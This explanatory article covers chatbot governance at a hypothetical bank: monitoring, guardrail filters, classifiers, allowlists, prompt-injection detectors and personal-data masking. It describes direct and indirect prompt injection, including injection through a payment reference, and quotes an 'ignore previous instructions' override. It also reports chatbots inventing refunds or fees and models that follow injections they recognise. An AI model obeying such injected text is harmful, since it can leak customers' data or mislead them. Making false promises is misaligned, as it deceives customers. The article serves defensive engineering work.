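# AIOps for chatbot governance: monitoring, red teaming and filtering of answers

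## What AIOps and model governance mean for a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. The organisation that offers the chatbot (the operator) often rents the model from another company (the provider) and runs its own software around it. That software checks what users send, checks or changes the answers, keeps records, and raises alarms when traffic shifts. Engineers call running this software AIOps, among other names. Model governance includes deciding what the software should enforce.

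### Two meanings of AIOps

AIOps is short for "artificial intelligence for IT operations". *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits the research and advisory firm Gartner with introducing the term in 2016, while IBM's *Three reasons AIOps is the future of ITOps* gives the year as 2017. In its older sense, AIOps is machine learning that helps keep computer systems running. A large online service emits telemetry: measurements such as processor load and response time, logs of individual events, and traces that follow one request from server to server. AIOps software learns what normal telemetry looks like and flags departures from it (anomaly detection). It also groups alerts that probably share an origin (event correlation), so that one failed database produces one incident instead of hundreds of separate alerts. Root-cause analysis then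 looks for the component that failed first, and automated repair restarts it or restores an earlier version. Repair has lagged behind the other steps. Zhang and colleagues observe that in the deep-learning systems that preceded LLMs, automation mostly stopped at sending the incident to the right team or suggesting a fix.

Gartner has since renamed the product category from "AIOps platforms" to "event intelligence solutions", according to Bailey's *How IBM Cloud Pak for AIOps delivers unified operations management*, though several products in Gartner's *Event Intelligence Solutions Reviews and Ratings* still have "AIOps" in their names.

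In its newer sense, AIOps means the operations that support an AI system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses it this way in its guidance for companies that build on language models. AWS's *AI Ops Overview* applies the term to the whole life of a generative AI application, even if the operator only calls someone else's model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). AWS concedes that the definition isn't settled and that people use "AI Ops", "GenAI Ops" and "LLM Ops" interchangeably. Its own usage is also inconsistent: *The Three Phases of AI Ops*, an AWS blog post by Arora and Soukhavong, uses the term in Gartner's sense, machine learning applied to cloud operations.

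The same literature also uses the related terms MLOps, the practice of building, releasing and monitoring machine-learning models, and LLMOps, its extension to language models. Few LLMOps teams train a model from scratch, as *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) points out, so they work instead on prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the cost of each call. LLMOps is therefore nearly the same as AIOps in the newer sense.

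A chatbot needs AIOps in the newer sense, which covers running the chatbot safely, and in Gartner's sense, which includes a detector that raises an alarm when the share of blocked messages doubles overnight.

### Model governance at a bank

A hypothetical bank runs a customer chatbot that receives one million messages a day, about twelve a second on average. The bank rents the chatbot's model through an API. Its written policy allows the chatbot to explain products and fees and to tell customers how to report a lost card. The policy forbids it from recommending investments, disclosing one customer's data to another, or promising anybody money.

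Model governance means deciding what a deployed model may do, enforcing those decisions, keeping records, and naming who is responsible for the results. At the bank, the compliance department writes the policy and engineers turn it into automatic checks. The bank stores conversations as a record of what the chatbot told each customer. When the chatbot misleads someone, a designated manager has to explain why and make sure the problem stops.

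Banks applied model governance to credit-scoring models long before they had chatbots, and US regulators have guidance for it. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced the OCC's 2011 guidance. The new text covers testing, validation, monitoring, roles and products bought from vendors, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI as novel and fast-changing. It also states that the guidance is not enforceable. Even so, examiners were questioning banks in June about chatbots and similar systems, including their guardrails, human oversight, vendors and "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The sources said examiners were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management.

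A dedicated framework for examiners followed on November 4, 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners ask what a system has permission to do, whether someone can suspend it, and whether the bank's records are sufficient to reconstruct its significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements. None of this guidance lists the answers a chatbot should block, so a bank has to write its own list.

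### Fast, error-free and wrong

Suppose a customer writes, "I was in hospital and paid my card two days late. Can you take off the late fee?" The chatbot replies within two seconds that it has removed the fee and that the refund will arrive by Friday. But under the bank's rules only staff can waive a fee, and no one has waived this one.

Ordinary monitoring, the kind that tells an engineer whether a website is up, finds nothing to report here. The server responded, the response was quick, and no component returned an error. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have names for the difference. From three workshops and a review of 87 papers they derive six categories of monitoring. Operational monitoring measures whether a system keeps up a consistent service; functionality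 monitoring measures whether it still works as intended. The refund promise is a failure of function during perfect operation. (Their other categories are human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts, and the promise arguably belongs under compliance too, since the authors allow that the categories overlap.)

More testing before release would help only up to a point. The same input can produce different answers, and Rao and colleagues add that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The bank could have asked its chatbot about late fees fifty times without getting the promise.

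Older machine-learning systems are easier to evaluate than chatbots. A bank can compute how often a model predicted loan defaults correctly, because borrowers eventually repay or they don't. Most chatbot answers have no such outcome to check against. Because many different wordings would be correct, AWS's *Deploying generative AI applications* recommends combining automatic scoring, human evaluation and indirect signals, such as customers who keep rephrasing the same question. It is less clear how well the available tools do this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that they fall short of what practitioners need, but only in an aside about future work, because the review excluded LLMs.

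Most of the checking has to be automatic because people cannot read every message. At thirty seconds each, one million messages a day would take about 8,300 hours to read, which would require more than a thousand reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

### The path of one message

The late-fee message passes through the bank's system like this:

1. It first reaches the input filter. A filter, or guardrail, is an automatic check outside the model that can pass, block or change a message. This one looks for abuse and for attempts to get at other people's accounts, finds neither, and passes the message on.
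2. Search software retrieves the passages in the bank's own documents that best match the question, here the fee schedule and a page on customers in hardship. The model can then work from current rules as well as from whatever it absorbed in training.
3. The model receives one long text, made up of the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new message. It generates a draft answer, which contains the false promise.
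4. The output filter checks the draft. It could block it, or sanitise it by masking an account number, for example. The bank built this filter to find investment advice, personal data and insults. A promise of a refund is none of these, and the draft passes.
5. The customer reads the answer.
6. The bank's systems store the message, the passages, the draft, the score from each filter, and the versions of the model, prompt and filters in use at that moment.
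7. Friday comes without a refund and the customer complains. A reviewer opens the record and finds that the model had the right page in front of it and still produced the wrong answer. Better retrieval would not have helped.
8. The compliance department adds a line to the policy: the chatbot may explain how to ask for a waiver but may not grant one. Engineers add a check for promises of money to the output filter and put this conversation into the set of tests that every later version has to pass. They run the new check in shadow mode first, which means that it scores live traffic while its decisions have no effect.

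*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes placing a model between an input filter and an output filter as a common arrangement. The paper stresses that the filters have to be quick and use little computation because the customer is waiting while they run. The model may therefore use far more computation to produce an answer than the filters can use to check it.

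This chatbot can only produce text. If it could also pay refunds, the bank would need another check at a different point, because a filter that removes a false promise from an answer doesn't stop a payment. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes the boundary between model and user, where content filters work, from the boundary between an action the model proposes and the business system that would carry it out.

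### Training, system prompt and filter

A developer can also train the model not to promise refunds, or an operator can instruct it not to.

Training changes the model itself. Developers can remove harmful material from the text that a model first learns from. They then usually adjust the model using example answers and human ratings of its output, according to *RSafe* (2025). These changes apply in every conversation and need no extra software. But the provider trains the model for all its customers at once, so while it may train the model to refuse to give instructions for making weapons, it has no reason to teach it one bank's rule about late fees. Changing a model's parameters also takes a lot of computation and can make the model less responsive in general, according to *SEALGuard* (2025). Training can also make models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a failure that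 *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls persistent.

The system prompt is far easier to change. The bank can add "never promise a refund" in a minute, and probably should. The model then generates its answer from text that includes both this instruction and everything the customer has typed. The instruction makes a forbidden answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some users write inputs meant to make a model break its rules (jailbreaks), and a document that the search software retrieves can contain text that the model follows as if it were an instruction (prompt injection).

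A filter works outside the model. Once it has classed an answer as forbidden, ordinary program code withholds that answer, however strongly the conversation pushed the model towards it. The bank can test the filter separately, log its scores, adjust it at any time, and keep it when the provider replaces the model with a new version. The bank also doesn't have to build a filter from scratch. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lists OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and Meta's Llama Guard among the widely used ones. These detect general kinds of harm, so the bank would still have to enforce its rule about refunds itself.

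This is why operators who cannot retrain a model depend on filters. The bank rents its model through an API and has no access to the parameters. It can influence the answers by choosing the documents and writing the system prompt, but a check that can stop a finished answer has to be outside the model. AWS advises using several layers together because none of them is foolproof. The late-fee case is a small example of this. The bank's output filter was working, but it missed the promise because nobody had anticipated that failure.

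### False blocks and misses

Many filters are classifiers, models that sort a message into categories. A typical classifier gives each message a score, and the filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. It can go wrong in two ways. A false block stops a legitimate message, and a miss lets a forbidden one through. (Engineers also say "false positive" and "false negative".)

The table shows invented figures for one day at the bank's input filter. Of the million messages, 1,000 break the policy. The filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

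| | Filter passes it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate message | Correct pass: 989,010 | False block: 9,990 |
| Forbidden message | Miss: 50 | Correct block: 950 |

About 91% of the messages that this filter blocks are legitimate (9,990 out of 10,940), even though it wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate messages. Forbidden messages are so rare that 1% of the legitimate messages outnumber the 95% of forbidden messages that the filter catches. A figure for a filter's accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how common forbidden messages are in the traffic it will process.

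The bank can lower the threshold to block more answers, which reduces misses but adds false blocks, or raise it to do the reverse. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which differs from rule to rule. The bank might accept a hundred false blocks to prevent one disclosure of a stranger's account balance, but far fewer to prevent one rude reply.

False blocks are also easier to find than misses. Blocked messages are counted in the logs, and the customer may well complain, whereas a missed message looks in the records like any other that passed. The bank can estimate its false blocks by having people read a sample of the 10,940 blocked messages. To find the 50 misses, it has to search the 989,060 messages that the filter let through, and a random sample of a thousand of them would most likely contain none.

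## Checking the user's message before the model answers

An input filter runs before the model generates anything, so blocking a message takes little computation. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, tested this with 400 harmful requests on a safety system they had built for small language models. With the input check on, a request took 0.3 seconds on average, because the check stopped most of them. With it off, more requests went on to generation and to the checks on the answer, so the average rose to 4.0 seconds. The share of requests that drew an unsafe answer also rose, from 0.25% to 6.75%.

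An input filter helps only when the message itself is the problem, which wasn't the case with the question about the late fee. Besides abuse and attempts to access other people's accounts, the bank may want to block jailbreaks and requests unrelated to banking. The four common ways to recognise such messages require, respectively, writing patterns, collecting examples, labelling a training set and writing out the policy.

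### Fixed patterns

A fixed pattern is a rule about characters that engineers usually write as a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, such as "sixteen digits in a row" or "the word *ignore* followed within three words by *instructions*". The check takes the text of the message and returns whether it matched and, if so, the name of the rule.

Checking a message against a rule takes almost no time. In the log that Zhou and colleagues print, a rule stopped a message telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and explain how to make a bomb, with a recorded delay of 0 milliseconds. A harmless question about the capital of France took 917 milliseconds to go through the whole system and get an answer. The decision to block a message is also easy to audit, because the log identifies the rule.

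Pattern matching fails when someone rewords a request. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that combines regular expressions with several other techniques, and tests it on 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded instructions aimed at a model. The detector caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean documents. It caught all six attempts to extract data but only one of six attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt, because a polite request to display the prompt for an auditor looks like ordinary office prose. One component caught none of the 30, although it had scored perfectly on the developers' own synthetic test.

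Patterns also block legitimate messages. A bank customer's message saying "please ignore my earlier instructions and cancel the transfer" would match the rule about ignoring instructions.

### Similarity to stored examples

Comparing meanings instead of characters would avoid some of this. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If we treat two lists as arrows **a** and **b**, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

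cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The operator stores the embeddings of example messages, some allowed and some forbidden. For each new message, the filter computes an embedding, finds the nearest examples and compares the similarity with a threshold. It returns a score and the example that produced it.

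*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses a version that needs no example messages. The software retrieves passages from the railway documents and averages their similarity to the question. If the average is below 0.3, a threshold the developers chose in testing, the chatbot rejects the question as off-topic.

Similarity scores are a better indicator of a message's subject than of what the user wants done about it. Reversing an instruction often takes only one word, while restating it in fresh language changes nearly all of them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a filter meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Instructions to withhold a study drug from certain patients and to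 administer it to them had a similarity of 0.96, far above the 0.60 below which the alarm was set to go off.

Frias worked alone, with small sets of text, and tested checks on rewritten instructions rather than on chatbot messages. Some embedding models also did much better than the one in that filter. But the same difficulty can easily arise with chatbot messages. "What is the balance of my account?" and "What is the balance of my neighbour's account?" are nearly the same sentence, but the bank must answer only the first.

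A small language model can sort users' messages more accurately if the software first looks up similar examples and gives them to it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 2,002 questions from bank customers, which their system had to sort into 77 narrow categories. The model got 28% right when it had only the category definitions, and 83% when the software gave it the most similar examples from a stored set of five per category.

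### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes a message, sometimes with the conversation before it, and produces a label or score for each category of harm. It learns from messages labelled by people or other models, so it can recognise a threat even when the wording isn't on a blocklist.

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a general language model trained further to do nothing but label messages, and later models followed this approach with much more training data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, which came out in 2025 in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. Developers also still use NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's 2023 toolkit for connecting checks to a chatbot. Etikala (2026), in *Add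 NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, adds it to a banking assistant that might otherwise explain cheque fraud or answer off-topic requests, such as one for help with a chocolate cake.

Researchers often compare classifiers by F1, which combines the share of blocked messages that were forbidden with the share of forbidden messages that the classifier blocked. On the mixed test sets in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which cover both users' messages and answers, the leading models have similar scores. WildGuard scores 84.8, NemoGuard 83.2, Qwen3Guard 82.8 and the paper's own model 84.9.

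The F1 scores don't show how often a classifier blocks harmless messages that look harmful, which customers would notice. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are more prone to this, and they raise more false alarms when a harmless text contains more suspicious-sounding words. Llama Guard 3 and 4 classify more than 93% of these harmless messages correctly but do worse on the mixed sets. Since nearly all of a bank's traffic is legitimate, the bank might reasonably prefer a classifier that blocks fewer harmless messages, even if its F1 is lower.

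These classifiers can also detect only the categories they were trained on. *TRACE* lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as not supporting user-defined categories. None of them comes with a category for investment advice from a bank that doesn't offer it, so the bank would have to label examples and train its own classifier, then repeat both steps when the rule changed.

### A language model with the written policy

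The fourth kind of filter takes the policy and the message as input and outputs a verdict. The bank changes the filter by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model made for this purpose, which outputs its reasoning along with its conclusion. OpenAI recommends the model where policies have to change quickly or where there are too few examples to train a classifier.

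A model that works directly from a written policy isn't necessarily more accurate than a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The larger version of OpenAI's model also does no better than the smaller one on either of the report's two public test sets. Long policies are harder to apply because the model must first find the relevant clauses. According to *LPG* (2026), existing filters of this kind tend to either reason well but slowly or answer quickly with too little reasoning.

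Most of the delay comes from writing out the reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a filter with 4 billion parameters that generates 44 to 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, a customer would wait about 1.1 to 2.3 seconds for a hundred tokens of reasoning before the chatbot started on an answer. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the model first picks the relevant branch of a tree of policies and then judges the message by that branch alone. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average.

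Operators can combine several methods of checking input. The input check that Zhou and colleagues built uses a list of harmless patterns, a list of forbidden patterns, and Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injection. It admits any message that matches a harmless pattern, and blocks any other message that matches a forbidden pattern or that Prompt Guard 2 flags. This order reduces false blocks, but a forbidden request phrased to fit a harmless pattern would skip both remaining checks. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, their input and output checks together stopped 88% of the harmful ones and let through 89.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, as they configured it, stopped 52% of the harmful prompts and let through all the harmless ones.

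### Allowlists and blocklists

A filter can enforce a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist specifies what the chatbot must refuse, such as requests for another customer's data at a bank. An allowlist specifies what the chatbot is for, such as explaining fees and helping with lost cards, and the filter blocks everything else. An allowlist would therefore block a request for a cake recipe, which a blocklist lets through unless it covers such requests.

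An allowlist, by contrast, blocks legitimate questions that its author forgot to include. At a bank, for example, the author may forget that customers ask what happens to a joint account when a relative dies, and the filter will then block that question.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares allowlists and blocklists for Uber's own assistants and describes how the company's engineers draw them up. A language model that can read code examines the assistant's program, tools and system prompt, then drafts an allowlist of the requests the assistant supports. The filter then runs in shadow mode on real traffic, and the engineers add legitimate requests that the draft missed. The blocklist starts from known attacks and, if the assistant's owner wants, types of off-topic requests. Somebody has to decide which list applies where the two overlap, because conflicting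 entries make the filter's verdict less certain.

### Uber's experiment

Pal and colleagues tested the lists on 2,180 labelled messages, most of them synthetic. The messages cover four assistant roles: email and files, the workplace messaging service Slack, banking, and travel. Some are users' messages and others are the assistant's answers, so the results combine input and output filtering.

The harmless messages came partly from AgentDojo, a public test environment for AI assistants, and partly from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude refused to write attacks, so the engineers generated most of them from templates with slots for names, addresses and amounts. They created the harder out-of-scope messages by moving requests from one role to another. For example, a request to book a hotel is fluent, polite and proper, but the banking assistant shouldn't take it.

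The same language model served as the filter throughout, and only the text it received about the assistant changed. The table leaves out 180 messages that mix a legitimate request with a forbidden one.

| What the filter received | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic description of the assistant | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
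| First allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist alone | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

Open attacks are easy to catch, and even the generic description caught most of them. The lists performed differently on out-of-scope messages. The blocklist mostly covered attacks, so a request for a bank's chatbot to book a hotel matched nothing on it.

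Adding the blocklist to the allowlist looks like a fair trade in the table, because it cuts the misses from 4.7% to 2.0%. At the bank it would be a bad one. With 999,000 legitimate messages a day and 1,000 forbidden ones, the same rates would mean about 46,000 more false blocks a day in exchange for 27 fewer misses. (Uber nonetheless maintains a central blocklist of common attacks for all its assistants.)

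The allowlist's lead warrants some caution because Pal and colleagues built both the filter and the test. They labelled the messages according to the same allowlist that the filter then enforced, so the filter should do well. They also refined the list by studying its errors on these messages, but a list refined on one half of the messages still reached 96.0% accuracy on the other half. The gain therefore probably holds for messages of this kind, though real customers may write other kinds.

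Some messages combine a legitimate request, such as for a flight, with a request for something the assistant doesn't do. The filter blocked 92% of these mixed messages outright, including the legitimate part. If the operator's policy is that the legitimate part should be answered, the rate of false blocks rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

Pal and colleagues report false blocks below 1% and misses below 2% in live use, but give no sample size for either. The filter judges each message separately, and they limited their tests to attacks that a user types into the chat. The results therefore don't cover instructions hidden in documents, tampering with the assistant's tools or memory, or attacks spread over several messages.

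### Choosing the model and keeping the delay short

Uber's engineers tried four designs before settling on this one: similarity to stored examples, a trained classifier, a language model with the lists, and a hybrid that used the language model only when similarity gave no clear result. They published ratings rather than measurements. Similarity was fastest, but it needed a separate collection of examples for each assistant and let unfamiliar requests through. The trained classifier did well on the assistants in its training data but worse on new ones or after an assistant's rules changed, while the language model needed only a new list in those cases.

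They then compared five language models on messages for one of Uber's assistants. The fastest, Qwen2.5-3B, took a median of 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests, depending on the sample. The engineers chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 95 milliseconds and blocked at most 1% of legitimate requests, but let through 15% of the attacks, the most of the five. It can run faster than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters because it uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion for each token. A related model, Qwen3-VL-30B, let through 7% of the attacks and blocked 1% to 4% of legitimate requests, but at 150 milliseconds it was too slow. Uber gave up some security for speed and fewer false blocks, which may well be right for a company whose users mostly want to book a ride.

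Uber's target was to finish nine out of ten checks within 100 milliseconds. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic host couldn't meet it consistently, because each request had to travel to the provider and back. On Uber's own hardware, two features of the task save most of the time:

- The filter generates a single token, meaning either "allow" or "block". It writes no reasoning, so almost all the work lies in processing the text that goes in.
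- About 93% of that text is the same every time, since it consists of the instructions and the policy. The server processes this part once and keeps the result in memory (a cache), and each new message adds only its own few words.

With this set-up, one processor handling up to 50 checks a second completed half of them within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. The bank in the earlier example would need about 23 checks a second on average to check each message and each answer once.

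The server also rejects any text above 4,096 tokens before the model runs, to keep other requests fast. Such texts made up 2.1% of Uber's production traffic. The false-block rate of less than 1% presumably excludes them, unless most of them were illegitimate.

### Retrieved documents are input too

In the bank's system, the search software retrieves documents after the input filter has run, so they reach the model unchecked. The model receives them in the same text as the system prompt and the customer's message, and it cannot reliably distinguish the bank's instructions from material it is only meant to work with.

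*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in the user's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the chatbot but leaves instructions in a web page or document that the system may later retrieve. The user is then innocent and may be the victim.

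If the bank's chatbot can look up a customer's recent payments, anyone who sends the customer a small sum can get text to the model by writing it in the payment reference. The bank's own fee schedule is fairly safe, because only staff can edit it. To catch text inserted through a payment reference, a filter has to check each retrieved text before it reaches the model.

### How well detectors find injected instructions

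Several companies and research groups offer small classifiers that detect prompt injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated fifteen of them on what an assistant's tools return, such as calendar entries, order records and confirmations. He replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. The outputs of this first run were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the data and repeated the calls. A third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers about code.

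The three middle columns show the share of injections each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo outputs each detector flagged at its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | False alarms by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
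| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

A detector's rank on one test was a poor guide to its rank on another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA. Liu tested it only on attacks from the other half of BIPIA, but these were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables as the training texts. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When Liu put the attacks inside product names, PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than the nine it had not been trained on. Detection seems to depend more on the text around an attack than on the attack's wording.

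False alarms were more consistent between AgentDojo and τ-bench. PIGuard gave even the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an injection. If a single false alarm stops a task, PIGuard at its default setting would have stopped 60% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. Formatting caused some of the false alarms. On one AgentDojo set, removing the field names from the records cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%.

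BIPIA's emails are perhaps the closer comparison for a chatbot that retrieves prose. On those emails, the two detectors that did best on assistant data caught 38% and 4% of the attacks. A bank would need to test on its own documents. Liu's detection rates are also upper limits, because he used fixed attacks and a real attacker can adapt.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, studied attacks from the open web in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected pages that Perplexity's AI browser had visited between September 2025 and September 2026, and built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. Most of the injections are real. When asked whether a page contained an injection, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored an F1 of about 91 but flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of the clean pages but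 had a lower F1, between 84 and 87. A detector with 0.8 billion parameters, which Chen and colleagues had trained on other pairs from the same collection, had a higher F1 than both, between 93 and 98. Given PIGuard's record, that lead may shrink on pages from other sources.

Chen and colleagues' data collection also shows that real injections are rare among alarms. They pooled about 603,000 pages flagged by the browser's own classifier with pages that had matched fixed patterns. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept pages with at least four votes out of six. About 58,000 remained, so at most roughly one in ten of the classifier's alarms were confirmed.

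*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the injections two production detectors missed were about as likely to succeed as the ones they caught. Missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and caught attacks would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The detectors let through between 53% and 68% of all attacks able to succeed against the model behind them.

An operator also cannot assume that a model which recognises injections will resist them. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once asking them to carry out a user's task. Some models identified an injection when asked about it but followed it when carrying out the task.

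## Checking and cleaning the answer before the user sees it

An output filter examines the draft answer, so it can find faults that the input checks missed. It can also find faults that start inside the model, such as a made-up fee, which no check on the question could detect.

### What a filter can do with an answer

| Action | What the user gets | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The draft, unchanged | The time the check takes |
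| Block | A fixed reply, such as "I can't help with that here" | The whole answer, including the parts that were fine |
| Mask | The draft with a tag such as [NAME] over some details | Those details, and sometimes the sense of the sentence |
| Rewrite | An edited draft | A longer wait, and perhaps new mistakes |
| Generate again | A new draft | Roughly twice the wait, and perhaps the same fault again |
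| Hand over | A reply from an employee | Minutes or hours |

Commercial filters usually offer only some of these ways of handling a flagged answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking, masking (for sensitive information only) and a setting called "detect", which reports what the filter found and changes nothing.

Slack mostly avoids fixed replies. When someone asks its assistant who their least productive colleague is, the assistant generates a refusal and may suggest a different question. This is friendlier than a fixed reply, but the refusal is also model output and can have faults. Rewritten and regenerated answers carry the same risk, so they have to go through the filter again. The operator should limit the number of attempts, or a persistent fault will keep the customer waiting indefinitely.

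Handing a message over to a person is the most expensive option. If the bank handed over 1% of its million daily messages and each took five minutes, it would need about a hundred employees working eight-hour shifts.

### An example draft

Suppose the bank's chatbot can look up regular payments. A customer asks, "Which of my accounts does my rent come out of, and how do I stop the payment?" The software retrieves the customer's list of payments and the bank's page on cancelling them, which explains how to do it in the app and mentions no fee. The model generates this draft:

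> Your rent comes out of account 4417 8820 on the first of each month. Stopping the payment costs $15. You can do it yourself at northbank-payments.example/stop.

In the bank chatbot's draft answer, the account number is correct and belongs to the customer who asked. The model made up the fee, and nobody at the bank recognizes the website.

### Forbidden content

The bank first checks the draft answer for abuse, investment advice and promises of money. This check can use the same methods as an input filter, but an answer is often hard to judge without the question. If a customer asks whether to move their savings into shares and the draft is "Yes, now is a good time", the draft alone hardly looks like investment advice.

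Some commercial filters judge the answer alone. Google's filtering service, Model Armor, inspects every prompt and every response independently and keeps no conversation history, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. A bank that wanted to catch short answers like this one would need a classifier that also receives the question, which means processing more text for each check.

The draft about the rent contains nothing on the list, so it passes.

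### Personal data

Software finds personal data with a fixed format, such as card numbers and email addresses, by matching patterns. Names and places have no fixed format, so the software uses named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the words in a sentence that name people, places and so on.

Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, combines the two. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes one component that returns the type, position and confidence score of each item it finds, and another that replaces the item with a placeholder. The scores aren't probabilities. A pattern match gets 0.85 or 1.0 depending on a checksum, a calculation on the digits that most random numbers fail. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.9, it can't assume that nine out of ten detections will be right.

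In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations or missing punctuation. They generated all the texts from templates. The table shows each tool's recall, the share of items it found.

| Item | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
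| Places | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |
| Phone numbers | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Card numbers | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| US Social Security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

A chatbot's answers are usually tidy, so the tidy columns are probably the better guide, except when an answer repeats what the customer typed. The figures for places may understate performance because the templates contained invented towns such as "Kellieborough".

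The scoring also differs from what a masking filter needs. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found if the tool marked any part of it, but a filter that masks half an account number has failed. On the other hand, Qwen's poor result on card numbers came largely from labelling them as Social Security numbers. A filter would still have masked those numbers, under the wrong tag. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) therefore scores Presidio both with and without credit for the right label. Presidio found every email address without a false alarm, but its precision and recall for places were only between 52% and 62%. (Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data.)

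Results get much worse with more types of data and more languages. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. Presidio's F1 was 0.195, compared with 0.818 on the tidy texts of Zafar and Nowaczyk. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model made for this task, scored 0.512, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.636. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health information and criminal records, while Claude found 77%. Presidio also found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number.

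These scores reflect limits in Presidio's coverage more than in its quality. Its recognisers are configurable, so a bank can write a pattern to find its own account numbers in English text, but it shouldn't expect Presidio to detect that an answer mentions a customer's illness.

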